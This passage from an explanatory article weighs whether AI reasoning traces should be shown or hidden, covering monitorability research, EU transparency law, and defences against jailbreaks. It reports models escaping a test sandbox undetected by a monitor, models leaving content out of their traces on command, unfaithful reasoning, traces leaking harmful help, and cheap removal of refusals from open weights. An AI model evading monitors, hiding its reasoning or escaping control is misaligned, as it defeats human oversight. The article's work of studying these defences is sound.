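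A drawback of access by permission is that the developer chooses the auditors, whereas Adversa could study K2 Think and publish its findings without permission. The code tries to limit the developer's power. Developers must publish their selection criteria, may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days.

### Why overseers want traces

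AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Traces are useful evidence because they may show a plan before the model acts on it. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to review the actions and written reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

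One of AISI's experiments gives an idea of what a monitor can miss without traces. Testers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The tested model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the result doesn't show how many of these escapes a monitor would have caught by reading the traces.

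However, traces may be becoming less useful to overseers. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best result was about six minutes. As models work out more without writing it down, monitors can count on finding less of their reasoning in the trace.

Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their traces when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of this ability as reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can strengthen this ability,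 and it expected models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) concluded, partly from 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. By December, some of the properties relevant to monitoring were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

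Developers also have a reason to hide raw traces that is unrelated to jailbreaks. A company that shows them to the public will be tempted to train the model to write presentable ones, which may then leave out what a monitor needs to see. If a separate program writes a summary for users, the raw trace can stay untidy and keep that information.

### Do traces explain the answers?

A trace can help someone check an answer even if the model did not reach it that way. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on how it was produced. But to explain a decision, a trace must be faithful, meaning that the reasons in it are the ones that led to the decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its trace discusses only income. The trace would mislead the applicant even if every sentence in it were true.

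The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's traces usually determined whether it refused a harmful request. R1 refused if it concluded in the trace that the request was unsafe, and complied if the trace contained no such concern. But in some jailbreaks, R1 identified the danger in its trace and then helped anyway.

AISI's mathematics results are a reason for caution, since a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may not depend on what it does write. This indirect evidence shows that a trace could leave out the real reasons, but not how often this happens. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

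Some traces are also hard to understand, so publishing them would not explain much to anyone. Schoen found that a few ordinary English words appeared unusually often in the traces he read, and he estimated that their meaning was unclear about two-thirds of the time.

### Does the law require visible traces?

Polyakov's dilemma is worst for a company whose regulator requires visible reasoning. The EU AI Act does not appear to require any company to publish its model's traces. SecurityWeek reported that the Act requires explainability, so that users can understand how a model reached its conclusion, but this overstates the law as it applies to chatbots.

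The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists the duties that have applied since 2 August 2026, and none of them concerns reasoning traces. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

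The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, though these do not yet apply. Article 13(1) requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 concerns a person's right to an explanation of an individual decision. A bank might meet these duties with clear documentation and a short statement of the main reasons for its decision, while 15,000 words of raw reasoning could well fall short, especially if the reasoning was unfaithful.

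The EU's safety code suggests monitoring hidden reasoning traces, which implies that some developers hide them. The European Commission says that part of the code is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

SecurityWeek's American examples are no stronger. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, and President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI months before K2 Think launched. Polyakov's warning is still useful for companies that show raw traces because they think the law requires it.

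### Harmful content inside the trace

A rule leaked in a reasoning trace helps an attacker write the next request. A trace can also contain the harmful help itself, and then the attacker doesn't need another request.

Zhou and colleagues measured this in DeepSeek-R1 by having another model, GPT-4o, judge the traces and the answers by the same criteria.

| What the test asked of DeepSeek-R1 | Safe answers | Safe traces |
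|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Running harmful code | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% |

The traces were less safe than the answers on every test. The gap was widest for jailbreaks, where in at least 14% of cases the answer was safe but the trace was not. Sometimes R1 described harmful methods at length before flagging the problem and refusing. In milder cases, it mentioned related general information while redirecting the request towards a legitimate version.

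Hiding these traces would have helped only a little, because about two-thirds of R1's answers to the jailbreaks were also unsafe, as were more than nine in ten of its answers about cyberattacks.

The two risks need different checks, because deleting every mention of a rule would leave harmful instructions in place. Even both checks together would not stop every attack. Researchers have also jailbroken reasoning models with methods that don't rely on leaked rules, as Nolan reported in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (2025).

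### Defences and their costs

After testing K2 Think, Adversa AI proposed several defences, including filtered traces, limits on repeated attempts and decoy rules. It did not measure how well any of them worked or what drawbacks they would have. The table adds two defences that do not depend on hiding anything.

| Defence | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or summarising traces | The operator's rules, and users from harmful content in the trace | Users lose detail and may get an inaccurate summary |
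| Limiting repeated attempts | Against attacks that need many tries | Delays for people whose harmless requests the model refuses |
| Decoy rules in the trace | The real rules, by hiding them among false ones | Users can no longer trust the trace |
| Filters outside the model | Against harmful requests and output, even if the attacker knows the model's rules | Extra computing, and false alarms |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Against harmful requests, including on downloaded copies | The model may refuse harmless requests |

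Filtering would work well in the library example, where the library could cut the sentence about its instructions and leave "I should decline and offer the waiting list". The reader would lose almost nothing, and the library's staff could still read the original. A summary of a long proof is riskier, since it may skip the line that contains the error.

Limiting repeated attempts helps much more when an attacker needs many tries. Adversa suggests delays that grow exponentially. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles after each refusal, ten refusals would delay an attacker by 1,023 minutes, or about 17 hours. But K2 Think refused Adversa's car-theft request only twice, so this limit would have added just three minutes. An attacker could also open several accounts.

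Decoy rules seem to offer the worst tradeoff. They might waste an attacker's time, but they put deliberate falsehoods in a text meant to show people how the model works. They could mislead an outside auditor just as easily, unless the developer explained which rules were false.

A filter outside the model comes closest to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard, because it can still block a harmful answer after the model's own rules have leaked. It has to check the trace as well as the answer, or it will miss the kind of leak that Ali and Ewais found in GPT-5's reasoning.

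### People who run the model themselves

Most of these defences work only on the hosted service. Someone who runs K2 Think's open weights sees the raw trace, can attempt jailbreaks as often as they like and has no outside filter unless they install one.

Trained refusals come with the weights, and open models can have good ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from another Abu Dhabi institute, was among the safest in the test that CTC Sentinel published. But users can remove refusals. The article cites a case in which less than $200 of further training cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model, more than twice the size of K2 Think, to about 1%. Its test also included two models that others had stripped of their safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, but stripped versions circulate on the same public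 websites as the originals.

A determined attacker with the weights has little need for an oracle attack. The article recommends that, before publishing a model's weights, developers test how well its refusals survive attempts to remove them.
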